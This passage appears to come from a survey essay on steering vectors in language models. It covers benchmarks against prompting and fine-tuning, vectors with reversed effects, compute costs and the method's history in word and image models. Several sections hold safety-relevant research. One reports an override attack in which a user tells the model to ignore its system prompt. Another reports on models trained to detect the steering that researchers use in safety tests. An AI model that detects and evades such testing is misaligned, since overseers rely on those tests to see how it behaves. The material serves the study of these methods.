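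Bao and colleagues claim the best results yet on AxBench, which appears to be true among steering vectors. Their method beats prompting in two comparisons, though by only 0.04 points on Qwen, and clearly loses in a third. Prompting also leads RePS by about 0.26 points on Gemma 3 12B and 0.28 on 27B. So in 2026 a well-trained vector can compete with a prompt, which most vectors in the original benchmark could not, but these results don't show that steering generally beats prompting. The difference of means remains far behind both prompting and well-trained vectors on this task.

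### What steering damages, and what it resists

AxBench's fluency and relevance points only catch damage that a judge can see in a short answer. Bao and colleagues also gave the steered models a small version of the GSM8K maths test, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using preference-trained vectors:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
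|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompted to include a concept | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

A model that has to talk about bridges while doing sums will naturally lose some ability at the sums, and prompting also causes a small loss. But adding a vector at every token, at a strength that works well for inserting concepts, practically destroys the model's ability to do school maths. Weakening the vector to 80 or 50 per cent of full strength didn't solve the problem. Bao and colleagues think that steering four tokens does less harm because it disturbs attention patterns less, which would fit Luo and colleagues' findings on attention moving away from important tokens. Steering can also have side effects other than lost ability, as in Anthropic's bias test, where a feature about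 one political issue changed answers about another.

The four-token vector's narrow lead over prompting on Qwen also disappears on the maths prompts, where prompting had an AxBench score of 1.47 and the vector 1.08. The gap was wider in the Gemma models. Four steered tokens at the edges of a long text apparently have less influence than they do in a short prompt, and the prompts in the trials on ten concepts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens.

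Steering has an advantage over prompting when the user tries to override the model's restrictions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program could check, such as whether an answer contains a telephone number. They tried to stop the model from doing what each rule describes while the user told it to ignore its system prompt. A written prohibition at the start of the prompt scored 0.774 in Gemma 2 2B but 0.275 in Gemma 3 27B, presumably because the larger model is also better at following the user's instructions. A RePS vector scored 0.734 in the 27B model. Without such an attack, prompting suppressed ordinary concepts better than steering did (1.258 against 1.031 in the same model).

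### Steering against fine-tuning

Researchers disagreed in 2023 about whether Contrastive Activation Addition had beaten fine-tuning on sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues reported that the method was effective over and on top of fine-tuning. The comparison is open to doubt because fine-tuning has many settings, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which weights to train, and choosing them poorly makes any rival method look stronger.

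Claims from this period generally need some care. Turner and colleagues claim state-of-the-art (SOTA) results in the abstract of their paper on Activation Addition, but a co-author's copy describes the results as "substantial (but not SOTA)".

LoReFT scored three times as high as difference of means on AxBench, which is evidence against the broad claim that difference of means can replace fine-tuning. But AxBench tested how well methods insert topics, so the result may not apply to sycophancy.

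Wu, Yu and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison. They trained a single vector, LoRA and LoReFT on the same examples with the same preference objective:

| Model | Single vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

The simplest edit scored best in the larger models. Each concept had only 72 training pairs, and Krasheninnikov and Krueger's toy experiments also favoured plain vectors when data was scarce. Every combination got the same number of tuning runs (72 for the Gemma 2 models and 168 for the Gemma 3 models), but Wu, Yu and colleagues say a more exhaustive search might improve the results for LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT scored 0.436 in the largest model, where every other method improved, which looks more like poor tuning than the best LoReFT can do.

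"Fine-tuning" covers methods that train anything from a few thousand numbers to all of a model's weights. As I read these comparisons, none shows a steering vector outperforming all of those methods.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others, which an average score doesn't show. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a persona or a behaviour, and steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B with Contrastive Activation Addition at the last token.

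Steerability is the slope of a straight line that shows how a model's preference for a behaviour changes with steering strength. For each question, the preference is the model's score for the answer with the behaviour minus its score for the answer without it. The line is fitted to this difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and its slope is positive if the vector works as intended.

Suppose that at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the difference is −1, 1 and 3 for one question and 2, 1 and 0 for another. The slopes are 2 and −1. Their average is 0.5, so the vector seems to work, although it moves the difference in the wrong direction for the second question.

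In practice, slopes varied widely within every dataset and included negative values. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. A vector that only added noise would also give negative slopes about half the time. But in the datasets where steering was weakest, the slopes often formed two separate clusters, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

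Part of the cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the behaviour matched "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Balancing cancels the letter difference in the vector, as in the earlier example with 100 questions, but the model can still respond more strongly to that vector when the answer matching the behaviour is "B". Steering worked better towards "B" in one dataset about accepting correction, and better towards "A" in one about a model's awareness of being a language model. These preferences explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

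The vectors transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions for or against the behaviour. The rank correlation between a dataset's steerability with and without these instructions was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Transfer was better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved alike. This last correlation was weak, but it is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

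Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, although two models are few for such a general claim. Their tests also used only multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how often steering backfires in free text.

### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

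*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, August 2026) describes some steering vectors that have the opposite of their expected effect. These vectors separate text with a concept from text without it very well, and point towards the text with the concept, yet adding them makes the model express the concept *less* and subtracting them makes it express the concept more.

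An air conditioner shows how this is possible. It runs on hot days, so its hum is a good sign of heat, but switching it on cools the room. Similarly, a network could contain a component that becomes active when a concept is present and counteracts it. This is only one possible explanation, and Torop, Masoomi and Dy don't claim to have found the cause.

They found inverted vectors for five concepts, including corrigibility and short-sightedness, using differences of means at the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. A vector counts as inverted if it detects the concept well, has a large effect in the wrong direction, and does so fairly steadily as the strength changes. Reversing such a vector makes it useful, because its effect is wrong on average across inputs. This distinguishes it from the vectors in the previous experiment, since reversing a vector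 that moves half of the inputs the wrong way only changes which half that is.

The remaining problem is to find out which vectors need reversing without generating and scoring text for each one. Torop, Masoomi and Dy look at later heads that also detect the concept. They steer one head and measure how far a later head's output moves along its own concept direction μ:

response = average of (steered output − normal output) · μ / standard deviation of (normal output · μ)

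Adding a steering vector tends to make this response positive, so the later heads behave as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted vector tends to make the response negative.

This matters for Inference-Time Intervention because the method selects heads by how well they detect a concept, then pushes all of them in the same nominal direction, so some may counteract the rest. Reversing the vectors identified by this measure improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent. These opposing effects may help explain why other researchers have had mixed results with the method.

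### Is steering cheaper than prompting?

Papers on steering often mention that it takes little computation. A prompt takes up room in the context, and the model has to attend to it for every new token, while a steering vector only requires one addition. In the blog post *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, quantifies this saving and argues that it is negligible once the context is long.

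His estimate of the extra computation per generated token is

x(2d_k + d_v) / [4H² + C(2d_k + d_v)]

where x is the length of the steering prompt, C the total number of tokens in the context, H the width of the model, and d_k and d_v the sizes of the keys and values. For a model with 7 billion parameters, he uses H = 4,096 and d_k = d_v = 64.

His results are inconsistent. For a context of 4,096 tokens, his table gives 0.03 per cent for a 50-token prompt and 0.24 per cent for a 400-token prompt. In his summary, he says that prompts of 50 to 400 tokens add less than 0.06 per cent in contexts longer than that. Putting his numbers into his formula gives about 0.014 and 0.11 per cent for the same two prompts.

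The inputs are a bigger problem. A size of 64 is plausible for the keys of *one* attention head, but each layer has many heads. In a typical 7B model, such as Llama 2, they add up to 4,096. The term 4H² also covers only the four attention matrices. An MLP that expands the vector fourfold adds another 8H². Correcting these two points in turn gives:

| Estimate for a context of 4,096 tokens | 50-token prompt | 400-token prompt |
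|---|---|---|
| Wu's table | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| Wu's formula with his inputs | 0.014% | 0.11% |
| With keys and values of size 4,096 | 0.52% | 4.2% |
| With the MLP layers as well | 0.24% | 2.0% |

The model stores keys and values for every token in the context, so a prompt of x tokens in a context of C tokens takes up x/C of that memory. That is 1.2 per cent for a 50-token prompt and 9.8 per cent for a 400-token prompt, far above the summary's figure of 0.06 per cent for both computation and memory.

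By comparison, a steering vector adds very little computation, about 0.0002 per cent by Wu's formula, and storing it as a bias removes even that. Steering therefore adds hundreds or thousands of times less computation than a prompt, but in a long conversation it saves only a few per cent of the total. Wu's main point still holds after the corrections, although his figures were wrong. The saving matters more when the context is short, since a 400-token prompt takes up 78 per cent of a 512-token context.

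Steering also takes time to set up. According to Bao and colleagues, the usual way to choose a strength requires sampling hundreds of steered answers for every vector. For a temporary change in behaviour, writing an instruction in the prompt is probably quicker.

### Models that notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) show in *Steering Awareness* that a model can learn to detect when it is being steered. Researchers sometimes steer a model to test its safety, for example to see how it behaves when a certain trait is strengthened, and they usually assume that the model can't detect the steering.

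In one study, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The vectors were differences of means for 500 concepts, added at the last token of the prompt about two thirds of the way through the network. The training data also included random vectors, prompts that named the wrong concept, and examples without steering.

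After fine-tuning, the best of the seven models, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported the steering 95.5 per cent of the time on 121 new concepts and named the concept 71.2 per cent of the time. None of the seven reported steering on unsteered prompts. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 per cent of the vectors. Before fine-tuning, no model got above 8.1 per cent, so at least models like these need training to detect steering.

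Strength matters as one would expect. Gemma 2 9B noticed almost nothing below α = 1 and over 90 per cent at α = 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa derive the ideal detector's signal-to-noise ratio as

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. A vector stands out most in a direction where they seldom vary. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the vector (3,1) gives a ratio of 1.8 at α = 1, while the equally long vector (1,3) gives 3.0.

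The models learned to detect only some kinds of steering vector. Gemma 2 9B detected 91 per cent of vectors from a logistic regression probe, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference of means for the same concept. It detected 1 per cent of vectors from principal component analysis, which pointed in different directions. Someone could apparently steer such a model undetected by computing the vector another way.

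Detecting the vector didn't make the models less susceptible to it, either. In a test on factual questions, vectors pushed five of the models towards a particular wrong answer. All five fine-tuned versions gave that answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models produce nonsense, while the fine-tuned ones still gave fluent wrong answers.

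The training itself also did damage. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1 to 23 per cent. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Scaling the LoRA update to 90 per cent of its size raised that accuracy to 33.2 per cent, and the model still detected every vector in the test.

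## Earlier methods that moved representations along a direction

Researchers were adding vectors to learned representations ten years before Activation Addition, first for words and then for images. These methods differ in what they edit, how they find the direction, when they apply it and, importantly, whether a network then processes the result.

### Word analogies

Word2vec, developed at Google, gives every word a single vector. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues trained small networks to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word (*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, 2013). The useful result was the table of word vectors, which is much like the embedding table at the start of a transformer.

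To find the word that is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big", they computed

x = vector("biggest") − vector("big") + vector("small")

and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to x. The best-known example, which they took from earlier work, is "king" − "man" + "woman", which leads to "queen".

They wrote 19,544 questions of this kind, on topics such as capitals, currencies, plurals and verb forms, and accepted only the exact word as an answer. Their best method for questions about meaning scored 55 per cent on those questions and 59 per cent on questions about grammar. Vectors from an older recurrent language model trained on the same data scored 9 and 36 per cent.

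The difference "biggest" − "big" serves as the steering vector here, and it comes from a single pair, as in Activation Addition. But the program only compares the sum with a list of stored vectors and doesn't run a network on it.

In that comparison, Mikolov and colleagues also excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers, which affects the results a lot. When Linzen (2016) dropped this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word to x was the starting word ("small" in the example) in 93 per cent of cases and the word corresponding to "biggest" in another 5 per cent.

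Even with the rule in place, some of the success had little to do with the direction. Linzen got 60 per cent of the questions right by adding the first pair's difference to the starting word. Ignoring the first pair and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour still got about 24 per cent right, and 70 per cent for plurals, because a plural such as "bananas" tends to be close to its singular. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it got 45 per cent of the plurals right.

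So the test partly measures whether related words are neighbours. It would be wrong to conclude that the shared directions don't exist, though, because the test without the exclusion rule is very strict. Call the starting word b, the right answer b\*, the difference between them o_b, and the difference taken from the other pair o_a. If all word vectors have length 1, then b + o_a is closer to b\* than to b only when

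2 o_a · o_b > ‖o_b‖²

If the two differences are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60° for the analogy to succeed. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so two differences at 70° have a lot in common but still fail. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the analogy score into similar terms and also finds that the part the differences share is too small to outweigh the distance between b and b\*.

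Analogies of this kind also exist inside modern language models, but are easier to find in filtered activations. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), Feucht, Wallace and Bau ran country and city names through Llama-2-7b after the words "She travelled to", and used the activation at the last token as each name's vector. Arithmetic on these raw activations found the right capital at best about 50 per cent of the time.

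The same group had earlier identified attention heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its spelling. Feucht and colleagues built a matrix from the weights of each type of head and applied it to the activations before doing the arithmetic. The meaning matrix brought accuracy on capitals to a level comparable to the model's accuracy when prompted with examples, and the spelling matrix raised accuracy on pairs like "code" and "coding" from about 30 to about 80 per cent. The raw activations evidently mix meaning and spelling, which blurs the differences between activations.

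### Removing gender from word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues at Boston University and Microsoft used a direction to remove gender bias from word vectors, rather than to add something to them. Their word2vec vectors had 300 numbers each and were trained on Google News. The arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to…" with "queen" also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

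They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and used principal component analysis to find a gender direction g. They first subtracted each pair's average from both of its words, which left one word with plus half the pair's difference and the other with minus half. This avoids the centring problem described earlier, because the resulting vectors average zero without random sign flips.

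For every word that should be neutral, they then removed the component along g and restored the length to 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

For example, if the first coordinate were gender, removing it would change a vector for "nurse" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 would give (0, 1). Researchers now apply the same projection, without the rescaling, to a language model's activations. A second step made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only along the gender direction g, so that "babysit" would be equally close to both.

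Crowd workers judged 150 analogies that the vectors generated for "she" and "he". A majority of the workers considered 19 per cent of the analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6 per cent after it. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0 per cent. Bolukbasi and colleagues had only a few examples of indirect bias, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football", but those examples improved.

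They edited the table once, before anyone used it. The paper from the same year mentions that a 2015 blog post by Benjamin Schmidt had independently proposed removing gender dimensions from word vectors.

### Arithmetic on generated faces

Editing a word vector can only lead to another word in the vocabulary, whereas an image generator can turn an edited vector of its own into a new picture.

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied word2vec's vector arithmetic to images of faces. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Their latent vectors had 100 numbers each. They picked generated faces that shared a property and averaged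 the latent vectors behind them. When they took the average for men with glasses, subtracted the average for men without glasses and added the average for women without glasses, the generator turned the result into images of women with glasses.

Using one face per concept gave unstable results, but averaging three made them stable. They also made a "turn" vector from faces looking left and faces looking right, and adding different amounts of it rotated other faces. The evidence is all pictures, with no measure of how often the arithmetic works.

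Another experiment in the same paper edited activations inside the network. Radford and colleagues drew boxes around 52 windows in generated images of bedrooms and trained a logistic regression to recognise windows from the activations in one of the generator's later layers. They then switched off all 200 feature maps (grids of activations from one filter) with positive weights in the regression. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put doors or mirrors in their place, though the images got somewhat worse. This method is closer to ablation than to adding a vector, but it uses a probe to choose which activations to change while the network runs, as Inference-Time Intervention later did with attention heads.

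A plain GAN can't tell us which latent vector corresponds to a given photograph. An autoencoder can, because its encoder turns images into latent vectors and its decoder turns them back. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, combined the two kinds of network and trained the result on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The photographs came with labels for 40 attributes, such as glasses or a fringe, which they used only after training. For each attribute they computed

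v = average latent vector with the attribute − average latent vector without it

and added v to the latent vectors of other faces before decoding them. This is a difference of means in its current form, and it had a problem that is still familiar. Most people with moustaches in the photographs were men, so the moustache vector also made faces more masculine.

### The smile vector

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, studied this problem in detail, after an online service that added smiles to people's photographs and removed them turned out to change their apparent gender as well. The counts in the training photographs explain why:

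| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

Men make up 35 per cent of the smiling group and 48 per cent of the non-smiling group. The smile vector therefore includes about −0.13 times the difference between men and women, so subtracting it to remove a smile also makes the face more male. White removed this effect by repeating photographs until the dataset was balanced for smiling and sex. The same method separated smiling from having an open mouth, although these were much more strongly correlated (75 per cent of smiling people and 23 per cent of the rest had their mouths open).

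Balancing works only if someone has labelled the unwanted attribute. White had this problem with a vector for removing blur. The autoencoder's images tended to be blurry, so the vector was meant to be added to every latent vector as a constant offset. It reduced the blur but also made pictures brighter, apparently because the people who labelled the photographs were more likely to call dark ones blurry. There were no labels for brightness, so White blurred copies of ordinary photographs with a filter and subtracted the average latent vector of one set from that of the other. The new vector sharpened the images without brightening them.

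This is a contrast set in which the two members of each pair differ in exactly one respect. Such a set is easier to make for blur than for honesty, because no filter can make an honest answer dishonest without changing anything else.

White also used attribute vectors as classifiers, by taking the dot product of a face's latent vector with the attribute vector. With one autoencoder, this method averaged 86 per cent accuracy over the 40 attributes, compared with 87 per cent for the best supervised method in White's comparison. I wouldn't rely much on the average, because some of the attributes are rare and a classifier that always answered "no" would do well on them. For smiling, which applies to about half the faces, accuracy was 87 per cent with the autoencoder and 68 per cent with a GAN.

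By 2016, the edit also had the same notation as steering vectors. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) writes it as z + αz_smiling. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) computes the vector from 2,000 smiling and 2,000 non-smiling faces and raises α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Later researchers looked for directions in better image generators, using methods that language model researchers would also adopt. Shen and colleagues (2019) trained linear classifiers on the latent vectors of face generators and moved along the direction each classifier had learned. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen and colleagues applied principal component analysis to unlabelled samples and named each component after seeing what it did to the images. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders also find directions first and name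 them afterwards.

### Deep Feature Interpolation

The other image methods that add a vector add it in the latent space, which is the generator's input. Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, instead edited the hidden activations of VGG-19, an image classifier. Someone else had trained it to recognise objects such as dogs and cars, and it can't generate images.

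Suppose we want to add a beard to a photograph x. Deep Feature Interpolation has four steps:

1. Run VGG-19 on 100 photographs of men with beards and 100 without, all similar to x, and record the activations φ at three layers.
2. Subtract the average without beards from the average with beards, which gives w.
3. Compute φ(x) + αw.
4. Search for an image z whose own activations φ(z) are as close as possible to φ(x) + αw.

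The first three steps are almost exactly how researchers make and add a difference-of-means steering vector today. The network is already trained and stays frozen, the vector comes from labelled examples without any training, and a number α sets the strength. Upchurch and colleagues argue that because a classifier's final layer is linear, the layers before it must arrange images so that straight lines separate the classes. They conclude that a single direction should be enough to move an image from one class to another. This argument is close to the linear representation hypothesis, although we now know from the inverted steering vectors in language models that a direction can separate two groups well and still have the wrong effect.

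Many of the practical problems also match:

- If the photographs with the attribute show older people than those without it, w includes ageing.
- A small α can leave ghostly traces, and a large one makes the image look unnatural.
- The choice of layer is a compromise. Deeper layers are better for moving in a straight line, while earlier ones keep more of the detail needed to rebuild the image.
- The faces have to be aligned, because each activation belongs to a place in the image. Activation Addition has a comparable difficulty when two prompts have their words in different positions.

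When Upchurch and colleagues averaged over too many faces, the filled-in face had a nose with two tips, because the average mixed people facing left with people facing right. Averaging two common states can produce one that never occurs. Presumably the same can happen when researchers average activations over very different texts, though it would be harder to see.

The method differs from steering in its fourth step. After adding a steering vector, researchers let the network continue, and its later layers turn the change into text. VGG-19's later layers would only produce a label such as "bow tie". Deep Feature Interpolation therefore uses gradient descent on the pixels to find an image that produces the changed activations, which took 20 seconds for a small image and five minutes for one of 1,280 by 960 pixels. Akar solves much the same problem when searching for a text that reproduces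 the activations of a steered language model. The vector w also varies somewhat between images, because the method chooses new comparison photographs for each one.

Upchurch and colleagues asked 136 crowd workers to compare edits made by Deep Feature Interpolation with edits made by Larsen and colleagues' method, on 38 faces and six attributes. The workers picked the image that best showed the attribute while keeping the person recognisable. They preferred Deep Feature Interpolation by 12 to 1 overall, with the smallest margin for making someone older (4.6 to 1) and the largest for glasses (38 to 1). The comparison covered only men, and Larsen and colleagues' method had to rebuild the whole face from a compressed vector, which tends to lose identity regardless of the direction added. Still, a plain difference of means in a classifier's activations evidently allowed good edits.

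### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in a 2017 paper on interpreting image classifiers. The method uses a direction to study a network instead of changing its output. To test whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, they collected images of stripes and random images, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to that linear classifier's boundary, so it is the direction of a probe.

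They then measured how sensitive the zebra score f is to movement along v:

S = ∇f(h) · v ≈ (f(h + εv) − f(h)) / ε, for a very small ε

The right-hand side describes steering with a tiny strength, and S is the effect per unit of strength. The final score for a concept is the share of zebra images with a positive S. If more stripes would raise the zebra score in 80 of 100 images, the final score for stripes is 0.8.

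Because S is a derivative, it describes only what happens near the original activation, not over the larger steps that steering usually involves.

### Shifts that a network learns to make

FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which Perez and colleagues also introduced in 2017, builds the addition into the network. They wanted a model to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, such as how many cubes are red. One network reads the question and outputs two lists of numbers, γ and β, for each of several layers in a second network that processes the picture. Each of those layers then computes

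h ← γ ⊙ h + β

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry (in an image network, every location within a feature map gets the same γ and β). In the terms used for steering, this is an affine map. If γ consists of ones, what remains is the addition of a vector β to the activations, with the rest of the question's influence gone.

But a trained network computes a new β for each question, and the layers that receive it learn to use it during the same training. A language model's layers are not trained to use a steering vector. Perez and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of the answers, but they also plotted the values of γ and β and altered them after training. To handle combinations absent from the training data, they added and subtracted the values for different questions, much as in word2vec analogies.

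### Plug and Play Language Models

In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri and colleagues extended the control of hidden activations to large language models. They froze GPT-2's weights and added a small attribute model that estimates how well a text fits a topic or sentiment. The attribute model could be as simple as a list of words about politics or a single-layer classifier. Turner and colleagues call the method an early antecedent of activation engineering.

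For every new token, the method starts from H, the keys and values that the attention heads have stored for the text so far. It calculates how to change them so that the attribute a becomes more probable, and takes a few steps in that direction. Apart from a rescaling of the gradient, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

GPT-2 then predicts the next token from H + ΔH. Further terms keep its predictions close to those of the unmodified model, because otherwise the text would satisfy the attribute model but make no sense. Dathathri and colleagues had people and automatic classifiers rate whether the text had the intended topic or sentiment, and also checked its fluency.

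This method computes a new direction for every token, so it produces no reusable vector, and each token requires several forward and backward passes through the model. But unlike a fixed vector, the change adapts to the attribute model's output for the current text. The sentence vectors that Subramani and colleagues published in 2022 also come from gradient descent, but their search produces a vector that can be stored.

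### Arithmetic on weights

Task arithmetic applies the same algebra to the weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original + λτ

They called τ a task vector. (The task vectors that Hendel and colleagues found in 2023 are activations and share only the name.) Adding several task vectors gave one model the abilities of several fine-tuned ones. Subtracting a task vector weakened an ability. For example, a language model wrote toxic text less often after they subtracted the vector obtained by fine-tuning it on toxic comments. They also tried analogies between tasks, using sums of the form τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), as in word2vec.

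A task vector has one entry for each of the model's weights, and it usually changes how the model responds to its input instead of adding a constant. In the special case where fine-tuning changes only one layer's bias, τ is a steering vector for that layer and λ is its strength.

### The methods side by side

Turner and colleagues sort earlier methods by whether they change weights or activations and by how they obtain the vector. The table adds when each edit happens and what uses the edited numbers:

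| Method | What it edits | Source of the direction | When it applies | What uses the edited numbers | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec analogies (2013) | Word vectors | One pair of words | For each question | A search for the nearest word | Correct answers |
| GAN face arithmetic (2015) | Latent vector | Averages of about three faces per concept | Before generating | The whole generator | Examples only |
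| Attribute vectors (2015–16) | Latent vector | Difference of means | Between encoder and decoder | The decoder | Mostly examples; accuracy as classifiers |
| Debiasing (2016) | Word vectors | Principal component of ten pairs | Once, in the stored table | Any program that uses the table | Stereotyped analogies |
| Deep Feature Interpolation (2016) | Activations of a frozen classifier | Difference of means over similar images | For each image | A search for a matching image | Preferences of crowd workers |
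| Concept activation vectors (2017) | Nothing; measures a tiny shift in activations | Linear classifier | During analysis | The later layers, through their gradient | Sensitivity of a class to a concept |
| FiLM (2017) | Activations | A network trained with the rest of the model | Every run, in training and use | The later layers | Accuracy of answers |
| Plug and Play (2019) | Stored keys and values of a frozen language model | Gradient of an attribute model | Anew for every token | The language model | Topic, sentiment and fluency |
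| Task arithmetic (2022) | Weights | Weights after fine-tuning minus weights before | Once, before use | The whole model | Accuracy on tasks; toxicity |
| Activation Addition (2023) | Residual stream of a frozen language model | One pair of prompts | While processing the prompt | The later layers | Topic, sentiment and toxicity |
| Feature steering (2024) | Residual stream of a frozen language model | Dictionary from a sparse autoencoder | At every token | The later layers | Examples; later, social bias and general ability |

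## The dispute over whether steering is new

Most of the methods in that table are older than Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues announced in May 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites where many AI safety researchers publish and comment. People immediately began arguing about what was new about it. In their post, *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* (Turner and colleagues, 2023), they credit Subramani and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Hernandez and colleagues with having already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream. They claim to be the first to do it "without using machine optimization" to find the vectors.

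Turner and colleagues knew about the older work and covered it in an appendix, including word2vec, arithmetic on generated faces, the smile vector and Deep Feature Interpolation. They describe Larsen and colleagues' approach to faces as "very similar to ours" and write, "Honestly, there's a ton of prior work in the domain of generative models." But readers who skipped the appendix could easily think the technique was new, because one heading calls activation additions "a new way of interacting with LLMs" and the conclusion calls them "brand new".

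### The exchange of May 2023

Thomas Kwa, an early commenter, called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. Dan H, apparently the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, was less sure that it was new. He asked for a more thorough comparison with earlier papers, above all with task arithmetic, which he had eventually found mentioned in a footnote. His side of the argument appears in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*.

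Part of this complaint was a mistake. Daniel Filan pointed out that a formatting break had probably made the related-work section look as if it ended early, and Dan H agreed that it had. But he maintained his main point that if steering differed from task arithmetic only in editing activations instead of weights, he wanted a fuller discussion of that difference and preferably experiments comparing the two.

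Alex Turner replied that the methods were very different, because task arithmetic subtracts weights and needs fine-tuning to produce them. The team moved its scattered footnotes into the appendix and added a paragraph that calls task arithmetic a "dual" version of the team's technique.

That didn't satisfy jsteinhardt, apparently Jacob Steinhardt, another machine learning researcher. He acknowledged that the post was much more thorough than most on the site and that it cited most of the relevant branches of research. His objection was that all of them were variations on one idea, controlling a model by modifying its activations or weights. He gave three reasons:

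- Researchers can learn a direction or compute it by averaging, but averaging is roughly one step of gradient descent.
- An idea that works on weights usually works on activations too, and vice versa.
- Most of the earlier work was on images, but some of it had combined images and language.

He concluded that the team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that particularly interested them. Turner thanked him and said that he expected the comment to improve the post and the upcoming paper, and that he might respond to specific points later.

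A later summary, *ActAdd*, makes a more modest claim than "first", calling the method "unusual" in needing neither gradient descent nor training data beyond the contrast pair. The June 2024 version of the paper, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), lists three differences from word2vec and the smile vector. The vectors are "computed (with forward passes) rather than learned (with backward passes)", they act on activations instead of embeddings or weights, and users specify them in ordinary language. It also has a table that sorts earlier methods by how researchers obtained the vector and by whether it changes weights or activations, which are two of the distinctions that jsteinhardt had called unimportant.

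Activation Addition and the smile vector are both computed rather than learned, so that distinction doesn't separate them. Larsen and colleagues and White trained an autoencoder first, but they then computed their attribute vectors by running photographs through the encoder and averaging the results, with no backward pass. GPT-2 also had to be trained before Activation Addition could be applied to it. Activation Addition differs from word2vec and the smile vector in that it acts on activations, but Deep Feature Interpolation does this too. The difference that holds up best is that Activation Addition specifies the vector with two written prompts.

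### Is averaging one step of gradient descent?

For a logistic probe, jsteinhardt's first argument is exactly right under certain conditions. The probe converts θ · h + b into a probability p that the activation h has the property, and p is ½ when θ · h + b is 0.

Suppose there are n positive examples, labelled y = 1, and n negative ones, labelled y = 0. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to θ is

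(1/2n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ

If training starts with θ = 0 and b = 0, the probe gives every example a probability of ½. Each positive example then contributes −½h to the sum, and each negative one +½h. One step of size η against the gradient therefore gives

θ = (η/4) · (mean of the positive activations − mean of the negative activations)

which is a multiple of the difference of means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the step points along (3,1).

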